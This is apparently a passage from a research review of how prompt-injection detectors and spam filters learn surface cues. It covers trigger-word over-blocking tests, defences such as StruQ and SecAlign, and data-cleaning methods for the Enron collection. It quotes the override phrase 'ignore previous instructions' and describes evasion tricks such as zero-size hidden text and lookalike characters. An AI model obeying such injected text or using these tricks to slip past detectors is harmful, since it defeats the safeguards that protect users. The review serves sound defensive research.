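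A fair comparison would require training the same detector on four versions of the Enron dataset: the original, one without the chain letters and other lookalike text, one with details that identify the company masked, and one with both changes. Testing the four resulting detectors on another company's mail, labelled by the same rule, would show which change helps more.

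## Tests of prompt-injection detectors on harmless text

The best-documented case of classifiers learning surface features of attack text comes from prompt-injection detectors, not email filters. Several widely used detectors flag harmless prompts far more often when they contain words common in attacks. Researchers tested five detectors by deleting those words, which corrected more than half of the false alarms for two of them.

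### How detectors learn from attacks

A prompt-injection detector is usually a small classifier that checks a text before a language model reads it. It gives the text a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Developers train it much as they would a spam filter, using examples labelled as attacks or harmless. For example, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a detector on 15,666 attacks and 61,089 harmless texts, mostly from public datasets.

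Many attacks in these datasets repeat the phrase "ignore previous instructions", while people asking a chatbot for a recipe rarely use the word "ignore". A detector can therefore learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and wrongly flag a programmer's question about whether it's safe to ignore a warning.

Researchers, hobbyists and contestants in hacking competitions wrote many of the attacks in this training data, and language models generated others, so the evidence applies to naturally occurring text only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because real web injections also repeat a few templates. But these detectors flag too many harmless requests, whereas Bobe and colleagues suspected the opposite error, that chain letters teach a phishing detector to treat requests as safe.

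### The trigger-word test

Li and Liu created NotInject, the standard test for this kind of over-blocking. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and in a collection of attacks, and calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b(w) is the word's rank among harmless prompts and R_m(w) is its rank among attacks. A word that ranks 5,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks has a difference of 4,950, which makes it a candidate trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. Finally, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

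Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the harmless prompts containing trigger words, and two free detectors, Deepset and FMOPS, flagged about 95%. ProtectAIv2, another free detector, flagged 43%, and the commercial service LakeraGuard flagged 12%. The first three detectors also flagged 65 to 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can't be their only problem. Trigger words had a clearer effect on ProtectAIv2, which flagged 14% of ordinary prompts, 24% of prompts with one trigger word and 54% of prompts with three.

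Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would get 100%, although Li and Liu describe an accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing. LlamaGuard3, a general safety model, got 99.7% on NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks in their other tests.

Some newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models flagged none. These results don't measure how many injections the models would catch.

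### Changing one feature at a time

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, proposed a stricter design in which every input is harmless and only its position, one word or its topic changes. This resembles an experiment with planted cues, but the researchers tested existing defences and planted nothing in the training data.

They studied five detectors and two chat models, Llama 3 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the chat models with StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to resist injected instructions. To test the effect of a question's position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to answer each. The table shows the results for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

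| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injected instructions in the training data usually come late in the prompt, so the models may have learned to ignore whatever comes second. In another test, with five questions per prompt, Mistral without a defence kept answering, but the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on.

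The 90% figure for Llama 3 is less striking than it looks because the prompt put the second question in a separate "input" field. StruQ is supposed to make a model follow instructions in one field and treat the other as data, so not answering a question in the data field is arguably what the defence is for. Mistral's results are better evidence of a shortcut because its prompt had both questions in the same field. The researchers also counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, even if the model had just stopped after the first question.

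For the word test, the researchers describe inserting one trigger word into a harmless prompt and comparing the result with that of inserting a control word of similar length. They report that the control words had no such effect, but give no figures for them. The published rates come from a looser comparison between ordinary harmless prompts and the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three trigger words. The researchers then removed the trigger words from those 113 prompts and reran the detectors.

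| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Trigger-word prompts flagged | Flagged after removing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the most informative because they compare versions of the same prompts. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAIv2's rate by 30 percentage points, three-quarters of the gap between its rates on trigger-word and ordinary prompts. LakeraGuard's rate fell by only 11 points, out of a gap of 49. Deepset's fell by less than one point, a difference of one prompt. Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the word's effect.

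The ordinary prompts came from two other datasets, and they differ from the trigger-word prompts in more than vocabulary. For instance, 29 of the 113 trigger-word prompts are in the multilingual category, and a detector might flag those for their language. With only 113 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. That's too small to explain ProtectAIv2's drop, but it makes the smaller differences between detectors unreliable.

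LakeraGuard's result also conflicts with that of Li and Liu, who found in 2024 that it flagged only 20% of the same 113 prompts. The service may have changed since then, or the two teams may have used different settings. LakeraGuard, ProtectAIv2 and Deepset each have the same rate on ordinary prompts in both papers. If Li and colleagues reused the older figures, LakeraGuard's 49-point gap could partly come from comparing two versions of the service.

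Trigger words had less effect on the fine-tuned chat models, which classified each prompt as an injection or not. Llama 3 with SecAlign flagged 16% of the trigger-word prompts and none of the ordinary ones. Mistral with SecAlign flagged no trigger-word prompts, so training on attacks doesn't always produce this shortcut.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports much higher rates for the same two defences on 61 harmless samples. A model with StruQ refused about 70% of the samples with trigger words, including documentation about ignoring whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign's rate was 3 to 7% on general text but 45 to 65% on text about security. The model with SecAlign seems to have learned a narrower rule, in which "ignore" or "override" is suspicious only near security terms.

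Li and colleagues' topic test is the weakest of the three. The defended models did worse than the originals on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, with StruQ lowering Llama 3's average accuracy from 31.6% to 12.8%. But the researchers didn't test the models on topics from the defence training data, so the fine-tuning may have made them worse on every topic.

### Harmless prompts about security

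GPT-4o-mini wrote the NotInject prompts, and people may use the same words differently. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) therefore included harmless prompts from public collections. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts: a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested four existing detectors and safety models.

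Their test sets include disguised attacks, text from specialised fields and prompts in unusual formats. The set most relevant to over-blocking has 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The researchers had 600 of these written for this set, on subjects such as security education and the design of safeguards. They took the other 872 from three public collections, choosing prompts that mention instructions, security or similar subjects. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

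| Detector | F1 on ordinary test set | Purpose-written prompts flagged | Outside prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 33% | 46% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 48% | 46% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 48% | 31% |

These figures use a threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would flag fewer harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the outside prompts. The lowest average rates they could reach were 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for logistic regression and 28% for DistilBERT. They trained each detector five times from different random starting points, and even the best single run flagged 12%.

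Some of the logistic regression's largest weights towards "attack" are on the words "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "instructions". A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Shire and Kim can't inspect DistilBERT and DeBERTa in the same way. They hypothesize that these models also rely on superficial cues, which fits the errors, but they don't claim to have demonstrated it.

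If it is true, the cues include sentence patterns as well as words. DeBERTa flagged 59% of outside prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a…" or "imagine you are…", compared with 25% of those without them. People often use such phrases to ask a chatbot to play a role, such as a job interviewer.

Another possible cause is how Shire and Kim built the training data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, while many of the attacks kept their original wording. A detector could therefore have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmless text and other styles with attacks. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because DistilBERT flagged at most 3% of harmless medical, financial and programming text from other outside collections, though it flagged 25% of legal text.

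### Ordinary documents and emails

Of these tests, the one in Liu (2026), *Passing the Test You Trained On*, comes closest to using naturally occurring text. Liu ran fifteen detectors on about 7,500 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. The passages were not written to test a detector or selected for suspicious words.

ProtectAIv2 flagged only 1.2% of the emails and 0.5% of the web pages, so its high error rate on trigger-word prompts doesn't extend to ordinary correspondence, where such words are presumably less concentrated. It flagged 9.8% of the documentation, and PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, flagged 24.6%. The documentation that PIGuard flagged was full of tables, badges and links, not instructions. When Liu removed the formatting, the rates fell to 4.2% for ProtectAIv2 and 5.6% for PIGuard. Deepset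 and FMOPS flagged every documentation passage, so Liu left them out of the main comparison.

Formatting can also reveal which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 datasets, several of which contained only attacks or only harmless text. The harmless ones included Enron emails. The detectors took a language model's internal activity as input, and Fomin used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into more interpretable features. For each feature j, he then compared its weight w in the full detector with its weight after leaving out each dataset i in turn:

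r_j = minimum over i of [w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets]

Suppose a feature for email formatting has a weight of −2 towards "attack", and the weight shrinks to −0.2 when Fomin leaves the Enron emails out of training. The ratio of the new weight to the old, r, is then 0.1, and the feature is useful mainly for recognising Enron emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets in this way. A detector based on Llama 3.1 had a 99.6% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless text in ordinary tests, but only a 91.2% chance on datasets left out of training.

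A phishing detector has the same problem when it treats the word "enron" as a sign of legitimate mail. Some false alarms that seem to be caused by attack wording may therefore be caused by the text's unfamiliar source.

### Adding harmless lookalikes to training

An obvious remedy is to train the detector on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore", so that it relies less on them as evidence of an attack.

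To find words that wrongly triggered their trained detector, Li and Liu ran it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so they treated any flagged word as a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of those words, and retrained the detector from scratch with the new texts included. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%.

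Adding more texts reduced false alarms but made the detector miss more attacks. With 2,000 texts, it flagged only 7% of NotInject prompts but caught 71% of attacks. The researchers chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on their tests, so the published result somewhat overstates the detector's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and NotInject, following the same instructions, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that kind of text.

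Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, tested a detector for AI email assistants. It initially flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. After they added NotInject examples to its training data, it flagged 0.6%, and its F1 on one set of attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The training and test examples came from the same small dataset, so the improvement might not extend to harmless prompts from elsewhere.

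Shire and Kim retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa with 419 added training prompts that were harmless but mentioned security. These prompts resembled the purpose-written test prompts but didn't overlap with them.

| Detector | Purpose-written prompts flagged | Outside prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, before | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa, after | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, before | 48.4% | 46.1% |
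| DistilBERT, after | 1.2% | 39.0% |

The purpose-written prompts almost stopped causing errors, but the outside prompts caused nearly as many as before. DistilBERT's modest improvement on the outside prompts could be chance variation between training runs. Using anywhere from 100 to 419 extra prompts made no clear difference to the outside prompts. The detectors seem to have learned what the purpose-written prompts have in common, which is another surface pattern. Shire and Kim didn't try adding harmless prompts from the outside collections, so a more varied set might still work.

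This is a reason to question the advice to delete lookalike text from email datasets. A chain letter labeled "ham" is a harmless lookalike that real people wrote and somebody has already collected. Deleting such letters could make a phishing detector more likely to block requests from colleagues, especially if the remaining requests in the dataset are mostly scams.

### Caution or a shortcut

A developer could defend some of these false alarms as deliberate. If a missed attack lets someone steal a company's files, and a false alarm only means that a user has to rephrase a question, the detector should block a text even when an attack is fairly unlikely. Let p be the probability that the text is an attack, C_m the cost of missing one and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

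p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should block any text with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. It would then block many harmless texts even if it had learned no shortcut, so a high false positive rate alone doesn't show that a detector has learned one.

In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless lookalikes a score of at least 0.9, and very few scored between 0.1 and 0.9. If most false alarms had middling scores, raising the threshold should remove them before it lets many attacks through. Because DeBERTa scores so many of them as high as this, no threshold would make it accurate on attacks and also let security questions through.

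Caution also doesn't explain why a detector would change its answer when someone removes a word unrelated to the danger. By that standard, ProtectAIv2 has learned a shortcut, and LakeraGuard may have learned a weaker one. Deepset flags most harmless prompts with or without the trigger words, so its errors could come from extreme caution, a different shortcut or overly narrow training data.

Finally, Liu tested whether detectors that flag more harmless text also catch more attacks, using simulated results from the tools that AI agents use, such as banking and calendar programs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless results at its normal threshold, and gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text in a similar format,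 flagged none of the harmless results at its normal threshold. With its threshold set to flag 1% of them, it caught 82% of the attacks. Catching these attacks therefore did not require as many false alarms as PIGuard raised.

Horizon-Labs did worse than PIGuard on BIPIA, a set of attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. At the 1% setting, it caught 38% of the attacks, while PIGuard caught 95%. PIGuard had trained on more than a thousand examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks in this test. Each detector did best on text that looked like its training data, so a developer who wants a cautious detector would do better to train it on the kind of text it will screen, and then lower the threshold.

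## Methods for finding and filtering such text

Programs can find hidden text and known phrases fairly well. They are much less reliable at finding wrong labels in text, and a chain letter is hard to tell from ordinary mail without reading it. Even a perfect search wouldn't show whether the text it finds should be deleted, because several experiments suggest that deletion can fail to help a model or make it worse.

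### Hidden and disguised text

The most reliable way to find hidden text is to compare a message's code with what the reader sees. A program lays out the message as an email client would, calculates the size, colour and position of each piece of text, and marks whatever a reader couldn't see. Engineers can then strip that text from the training data and from incoming mail. Cisco Talos recommends stripping it before the message reaches any other part of the filter.

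Searching the code for suspicious styling is faster than rendering the message, but senders can evade it. In one phishing email that imitated Outlook, the sender defined a style with a font size of zero at the top of the document and used it throughout to hide random characters inside phrases such as "Password Expiry Notice". A program that checks only the styling attached directly to each piece of text would miss these characters. Other senders put the text in a box of zero width or crop it to a tiny rectangle. Rendering the message exposes all of these tricks, but a message inside a picture still requires a program that reads text in images.

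Both methods wrongly flag newsletters that hide a second layout for phones. Stripping the hidden layout usually does no harm, since the visible one has much the same text, but deleting the whole email would lose a legitimate message.

Disguised characters need a different treatment, normalisation. In a single fast pass through the text, a program deletes invisible characters, such as the zero-width ones that spammers put inside brand names, and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a conversion that turns extra-wide letters into normal ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", so the program also needs a table of letters that look the same in different alphabets. The typical error is damage to other languages. Persian uses a zero-width character in its normal spelling, so deleting it introduces misspellings. Converting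 every Cyrillic letter would ruin Russian mail, so it is safer to change only words that mix alphabets.

### Known phrases and odd wording

Phrase matching is fast enough to run on a billion web pages because a program can check a text against thousands of phrases at once. People must then review the matches, or samples from groups of similar matches, to remove false ones. In the search by Khodayari and colleagues, only 43% of the matches counted as real injections. A search for chain letters would also return false matches, since "forward this to" appears in ordinary office requests. Phrase matching misses any wording that is not on the list.

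C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, shows the risk of skipping the review. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the excluded pages and found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The list included the word "sex", so it could remove a page of health advice along with pornography. A list of chain-letter phrases could similarly remove far more mail between friends than mail between colleagues.

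A search for odd wording doesn't need a list. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "see you at lunch" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is about 5.6. If the model gives every word in a random list a probability of 0.0001, the list has a perplexity of 10,000.

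Averaging over a whole message can hide the padding. If a spammer adds 40 of those random words to a 360-word message with a perplexity of 5.6, the perplexity rises only to about 12. It's better to score short stretches separately. Scoring requires running a language model over every message, so it takes much more computation than phrase matching.

Filtering by perplexity misses fluent text, including chain letters and the stories that spammers hid in the campaign Barracuda reported. A widely copied chain letter may even have unusually low perplexity because the model has memorised it. Perplexity filters can also wrongly flag jargon, part numbers, computer code and languages the model handles poorly. In the Enron collection, a strict perplexity limit might remove the gas traders' shorthand and keep the jokes.

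### Language-model auditors

A language model can search text by meaning instead of by particular words. The engineer defines the target, gives examples, and has the model return a verdict and the passage that supports it. A simple program can confirm that the passage occurs in the email, and a person can then judge it. This takes one model call per email, plus the reviewers' time. When the target is rare, the model typically produces many false alarms, as in the Gemma audit. The model may also follow an instruction in the text it is checking.

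Before anyone relies on the flags, the audit needs a hand-labelled sample that includes emails the model didn't flag. The Gemma audit left 10,405 emails unflagged. If someone read 300 of these at random and found no target text, up to about 1% of the unflagged emails, or roughly 100, could still contain it. The audit also needs a control set of emails known to be clean, and separate counts of the flags in ham and spam.

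Ravuru and Srivastava compared six language models with human judgements to choose a judge for their study. They chose Qwen3-32B, which agreed with the majority of people on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs. People often disagree about those pairs, so the researchers also examined 100 edited texts that the judge had accepted in the study, and found that the edits had preserved the correct label in 94. A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the material, so an email audit needs a hand-labelled sample from the same emails it is auditing.

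### Wrong labels

Confident learning finds likely label errors by comparing each label with the predictions of models that never trained on it. The engineer divides the dataset into parts and trains a model for each part on all the others. Each label j then gets its own threshold:

t_j = average predicted probability of j, over the examples labelled j

An example is suspect if the model gives a different label a probability at least as high as the average for examples that carry that label. If emails labelled spam get an average spam probability of 80%, an email labelled ham is suspect at 85% but not at 70%. Most of the computation is in the extra training runs.

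Confident learning can miss most label errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of 40,000 scanned document pages, but confident learning estimated an error rate of only 2 to 6%, depending on the model. It found 5.1% of the bad labels on pages in the "email" category. In *CLEANANERCorp* (2024), a program based on confident learning detected 1,945 problems in an Arabic text dataset, but the corrections totalled 9,605 after a person had rechecked the whole dataset. One likely reason is that labellers make consistent mistakes, which the models learn to copy.

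A simpler rule is to flag every example whose predicted label differs from its given one. On the scanned pages, this found 23.5 to 38.4% of the wrong labels, but only 38.3 to 53.3% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. Bobe and colleagues applied a stricter version of this rule, mostly to emails the model had trained on. The rule is less informative on those emails because a model can memorise wrong labels.

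Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how completely memorisation can hide labelling errors. They trained image classifiers on data in which 8 to 58% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the classifiers disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels.

Their own method uses gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights in further training. It compares an example's gradient pattern with the average pattern for each label, and flags the example if another label fits better. On average, a random wrong label got a more suspicious score than a random right one 95% of the time for images but only 72% of the time for text (guessing would give 50%). In a set of news articles with 37.4% wrong labels, the method flagged no more than 1% of the examples when it used the language model RoBERTa. Finding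 wrong labels from a finished text classifier is therefore still a largely unsolved problem.

Each of these methods involves a choice between losing good data and keeping bad data. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained several classifiers and let them vote on each label. Removing an example when most classifiers disagreed with its label caught more errors than requiring all of them to disagree, but it also lost more good examples. Brodley and Friedl recommend requiring unanimous disagreement when data is scarce.

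### Examples that are hard or easy to learn

Dataset cartography records the probability that a model gives to each example's label after every pass through the training data. Examples with a high average probability are classed as easy, those with a low average as hard, and those whose probability varies a lot between passes as ambiguous. The paper that introduced the technique reports that hard examples often have wrong labels, and that ambiguous ones are especially useful for learning rules that work on other data. The method takes little extra computation if the probabilities are saved during training, but it can't be applied to a finished model without that record.

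If "forward this" predicts ham, a chain letter labelled ham would probably count as easy. The hard examples would include spam containing the phrase, which is the text that could correct the rule.

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes easy examples from a dataset. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes one version. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier 20 times on random parts of the data, and each time had it predict the labels of the rest. They deleted every example it got right more than 80% of the time, on the theory that such examples contain superficial cues.

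The classifiers use numerical summaries of the text from a larger language model, which has to process each text only once. For *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of about 53,000 reasoning problems, researchers fine-tuned the larger model on 6,000 of the problems, discarded those, and filtered the rest. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with spurious cues that nobody had identified beforehand.

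AFLite would be a poor choice for most email collections. Even naive Bayes classifies about 95% of held-out Enron mail correctly, so the 80% rule would delete nearly the whole dataset. The rule doesn't distinguish messages that are easy for good reasons, such as spam a linear classifier recognises by its offer of cheap pills, from messages it recognises by a quirk of the collection.

### Finding the cue instead of the example

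Several methods search for the cue itself. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) first listed the words that received the most attention in a BERT classifier. They then looked for words that were important in one dataset but not in another, and checked whether replacing each word with a synonym changed the model's accuracy. The dataset comparison also picks out legitimate words, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, which the synonym test helps to exclude. Of the top 50 words from a set of film reviews, people judged 2% to be shortcuts after the first step, 4% after the dataset comparison and 32% after the synonym test, so a person still had to reject most of the list.

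UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates more of the process. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. Another model checks the programs and sends faulty ones back for correction. After merging duplicates, UNMASK runs the programs on 5,000 labelled examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

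The next steps test whether the trained model uses a pattern. UNMASK first selects examples in which the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model makes the expected mistake unusually often. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The pattern's program confirms that it is gone, and the language-model judge checks the meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label. One pattern raised the odds of a contradiction label tenfold, but neither tested model relied on it.

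Finally, UNMASK uses the confirmed patterns to retrain the model. For CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, it selected equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern under each label, and Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy on the group of comments BERT classified least accurately rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% on the worst group.

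The same retraining didn't help with sentence pairs. A method that worked better gave the model less credit for predictions it could make from the patterns alone, and gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. On a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

UNMASK would suit a phrase such as "forward this", which a program can easily detect. It can't find the formal style of office mail, which nobody can write as a simple true-or-false test. Its edits may also change more than the intended pattern, and it often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate the influence of any one pattern.

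### Deleting, balancing, adding and masking

Deleting suspicious emails can strengthen the rule it was meant to remove. In the earlier invented example, "forward this" appeared in 40 ham messages and 4 spam messages, which gives a ratio of about 8.2 after adding 1 to each count. Suppose an auditor flags 30 of the ham messages and all 4 spam messages, perhaps because the spam looks more suspicious. Deleting the flagged messages leaves the phrase in 10 ham messages and no spam, so the ratio rises.

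| Change to the training data | Ham with the phrase | Spam with the phrase | Ratio in favour of ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Delete the 34 flagged messages | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Delete all 44 messages | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Balance by deleting 36 of the ham | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Balance by adding 36 spam messages | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Mask the phrase everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The auditor removed more than three-quarters of the messages with the phrase, but the ones it left all point the same way.

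The last four options give this filter the same ratio, but they could affect a language model differently. A model that sees the phrase under both labels has to use the rest of the message to predict the label. If the phrase never appears, the model may rely on what it learned about such phrases in pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models can learn from a minority of examples that contradict a bad rule, but not when there are too few. The 4 spam messages could therefore be among the most valuable in the dataset.

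Adding counterexamples keeps all the original data, but someone has to find or write the new examples. If these are too uniform, the model may learn to recognise only that kind of text, as the prompt-injection detectors did when developers added harmless lookalikes to the training data. Real emails from several organisations would probably work better than 36 messages from one template.

Masking replaces the cue with a blank and keeps the rest of the message. It takes little work once someone knows the cue, but its benefits may be small. When Wang, Yang and colleagues masked the shortcut words that people had confirmed, accuracy on other datasets rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, and in one case it fell by 0.6 points. In another experiment, they masked words such as "she" and "Mr." in the training biographies for a classifier that told surgeons from other physicians. The accuracy gap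 between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but overall accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.7%.

For lookalike text in email, balancing seems the best first choice, since it removes the association without removing every example of the phrase. Deletion makes more sense for duplicates, and for messages whose labels are wrong and can't be corrected.

### When removing a cue doesn't help

A model trained to ignore one shortcut may rely more on another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built datasets with two planted cues and trained BERT to ignore only one. They scored its reliance on each cue from 0.5 (none) to 1 (complete). In a task about synonyms and antonyms, giving less weight to examples with the targeted cue cut reliance on it from 0.90 to 0.49. Reliance on the other cue rose from 0.75 to nearly 1, and accuracy on texts with neither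 cue stayed at about 67%.

They also tried deleting the examples with the known cue. Deletion was the worst method when such examples were common, because it left the model little to learn from. When some labels were wrong, deletion also increased the model's reliance on the other cue more than any other method did. The planted cues were much stronger than a few chain letters would be, but the result supports the worry that deleting informal mail from Enron could make a detector rely more on office style.

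Filtering sometimes removes examples that were doing little harm. In *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) reversed 15% of the labels in part of the Enron spam collection, then trained a spam filter after removing the examples that various methods ranked lowest. They concluded that a small number of wrong labels made no significant difference to the filter's accuracy. Two methods found a decent share of the errors but produced less accurate filters, because the emails they kept were badly unbalanced between spam and legitimate email. The researchers' own method, which estimates how well a filter would perform after training on a given set of emails, found fewer errors than the best detector but still produced a filter with competitive accuracy.

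Randomly reversed labels are a fairly mild problem for a filter because the errors don't consistently link any phrase to either label. The experiment is good evidence that finding more bad examples doesn't necessarily produce a better filter, but it gives little reason to think that lookalike text is harmless.

### The experiment that would test the filtering claim

To test whether an email detector learns bad rules from flagged text, researchers could train the same detector on four versions of a collection: the full set, one without the flagged emails, one without an equal number of randomly chosen emails, and one with the suspected cue balanced across labels. Bobe and colleagues seem to have run their auditor only on held-out emails, so researchers would first have to run it on the training emails and check a sample of its flags.

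The random removals should have the same proportions of ham and spam as the flagged emails, or a change in the balance of labels could explain the result. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because chance differences between runs can be large. Every run should start from the same model, one not yet fine-tuned on email. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that continuing to train a finished model without the examples that caused its rare shortcuts left those shortcuts about as strong, even after 70 more passes through the data.

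The test emails should come from several outside sources, with labels that follow the same rules. The margin of error in overall accuracy could easily hide the effect of removing 4% of the training data. It is about 1.3 percentage points for a detector that gets 90% of 2,000 outside emails right. Researchers should therefore also compare the detector's answers on phishing emails with the suspected phrase added and on copies of the same emails with a neutral phrase of similar length added.

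| Result on outside mail | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Removing flagged emails beats both using all the data and removing random ones | The flagged emails did harm, and filtering helps |
| Balancing the cue does at least as well as removing flagged emails, and both beat using all the data | The cue's link to the label did the harm, so the text can stay |
| Removing flagged emails does no better than removing random ones | Filtering has no special benefit |
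| Removing flagged emails does worse than removing random ones | The flagged emails were useful |
| All four do about equally well, including on the added phrases | Any effect is too small to detect, and the detector's failures probably have another cause |

In their study of wrong labels, Li and colleagues ran three of the four versions, but only on images. Over 22 combinations of model and dataset, with five runs each, removing flagged examples raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points. Removing the same number at random changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The largest gains came when 60% of the labels were wrong. In one case, the method removed 4% of the examples, which is closer to the flag rate on Enron, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.1%. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment didn't measure whether filtering helps on data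 from other sources.

Wang and colleagues compared chosen Enron emails with a random selection and repeated the training ten times, but they too used test data from the same collection. No published study seems to have run all four versions on email. Doing so with five seeds per version would take 20 training runs on a collection of about 33,700 messages.
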